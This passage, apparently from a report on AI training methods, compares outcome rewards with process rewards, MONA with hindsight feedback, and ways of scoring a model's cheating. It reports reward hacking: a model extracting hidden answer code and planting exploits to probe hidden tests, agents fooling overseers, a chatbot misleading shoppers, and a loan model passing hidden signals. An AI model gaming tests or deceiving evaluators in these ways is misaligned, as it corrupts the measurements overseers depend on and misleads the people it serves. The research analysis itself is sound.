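Heath tested a less reliable overseer by replacing the perfect approval in the camera game with predictions from simple classifiers trained on examples of play. In his best run the program never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games. He trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. A program that usually fails at the task has little chance to cheat, as Heath points out, so this is very weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

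### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Training on results can also reward bad reasoning that happens to work. An *outcome reward* scores only a model's final answer, while a *process reward* scores the steps of its reasoning.

Suppose a model reasons soundly in half of its attempts at a set of maths problems and gets 95% of those right. In the other half it reasons unsoundly and gets 40% right. Sound reasoning then earns a reward in 0.5 × 0.95 = 47.5% of all attempts, and unsound reasoning in 0.5 × 0.40 = 20%. The share of rewarded answers that rest on unsound reasoning is

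0.20 / (0.475 + 0.20) ≈ 30%

More training can reduce this share. Suppose each round changes how common sound and unsound reasoning are in proportion to how often each earns a reward. Unsound attempts then fall from 50% to 30% after one round, 15% after two and 7% after three. Outcome rewards can therefore teach sound reasoning without anyone reading it, as long as it succeeds more often than unsound reasoning.

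More training on outcomes makes a misspecified reward do more harm when a bad method scores higher than a good one. Suppose the unsound attempts use a shortcut that passes the automatic check 98% of the time, while sound reasoning passes 95% of the time. The shortcut would grow from 50% of attempts to about 65% after 20 rounds and would keep spreading.

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared rewarding a model's final answers with giving it feedback on each step of school maths problems. Both methods produced about the same number of correct answers, and rewarding final answers needed less labelling. But the model needed feedback on its steps, or a reward model that imitated such feedback, to reason correctly. Their best system reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from the previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues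 used harder problems and had reward models pick the best of many solutions. A reward model trained on ratings of each step picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for one trained on final answers.

Process rewards can also fail, because whoever scores the steps can be fooled. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that it had trained its R1 model on maths and code with automatic checks of the results. It did not use another model to score the steps, partly because of the risk of reward hacking. Recent AI judges seldom miss broken reasoning when it appears beside a sound argument, but a model in training might learn to write flawed arguments that fool them.

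A process reward doesn't by itself stop an agent from using one step to set up a hack in the next. In the MONA experiments, the ordinary agents also received a score for their first step, and they still learned to cheat by taking first steps that looked acceptable and raised the later score.

### Three scores for one model

Any outcome reward also needs a definition of success. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR tried to measure the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

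| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement.

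A model's measured success rate depends on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 40 succeed honestly, 30 fail honestly and 30 involve cheating. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40 / 70 ≈ 57% if the evaluator discards those attempts. The 40% figure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the 30 tasks honestly. The 57% figure is a fair estimate only if the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if it tends to cheat when a task is too hard. Discarding the cheating also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

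A developer who trained a model on the 70% measure would reinforce the cheating along with the honest work. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating resembled a multi-step hack, because the model put exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR's evaluation can't show what kind of training led to this. METR also warned that a large drop in visible misbehaviour in future models could mean they had learned to evade detection.

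### Misled evaluators and corrupted measures

Liang and colleagues use hindsight feedback to keep a chatbot from misleading the person predicting the result, while Farquhar and colleagues use MONA to keep an agent from manipulating the result or its measurement.

| | Agent can't corrupt the measured result | Agent can corrupt the measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can't mislead the evaluator's forecast | Either method can work | Reward the forecast, as in MONA |
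| Agent can mislead the evaluator's forecast | Reward the result, as in hindsight feedback | Neither is safe alone |

The shopper who wants an 8K television belongs in the bottom left, because a chatbot can easily give her false hopes but can't change the television's resolution. The coding agent that writes its own tests belongs in the top right if its overseer can recognise a reasonable test. An agent that runs a business for months, writes its own accounts and explains its decisions to a busy manager may well belong in the bottom right.

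The two methods have opposite weaknesses. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval. If the shopper were the overseer, she would believe the false claim about 8K, and MONA would reward the chatbot for making it. Ordinary RLHF on single replies works much like this, so the experiments with simulated shoppers show how badly approval can fail when the overseer is easy to mislead.

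Farquhar and colleagues treat misleading advice as a single-step hack. For future systems far more capable than people, they think it safer to keep foresight feedback and deal with such hacks through *scalable oversight*, which means helping evaluators judge work they couldn't judge unaided. Their argument is reasonable for such systems, but they did not test it on advice. The trial with 200 people is more direct evidence about today's shopping chatbots, and it favours hindsight.

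A developer might combine the methods by using hindsight within a step and MONA between steps. The overseer would see a simulated result of one reply, such as whether the television has 8K, but rewards from the agent's later actions would not count towards that reply. This should work best when the result is a simple fact that the agent can't change. It would be riskier if the simulation included another decision maker, because the loan model learned to influence a simulated decision maker.

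Outcomes could also help train the overseer. A developer could compare old forecasts with what happened and correct the overseer's mistakes before using its approval to train an agent. The developer would have to use results that the agent could not have corrupted. An overseer trained on the loan scores, for example, might learn that a doubtful tone predicts a bad loan and start approving of the hidden signal. Neither team tested the two methods together.
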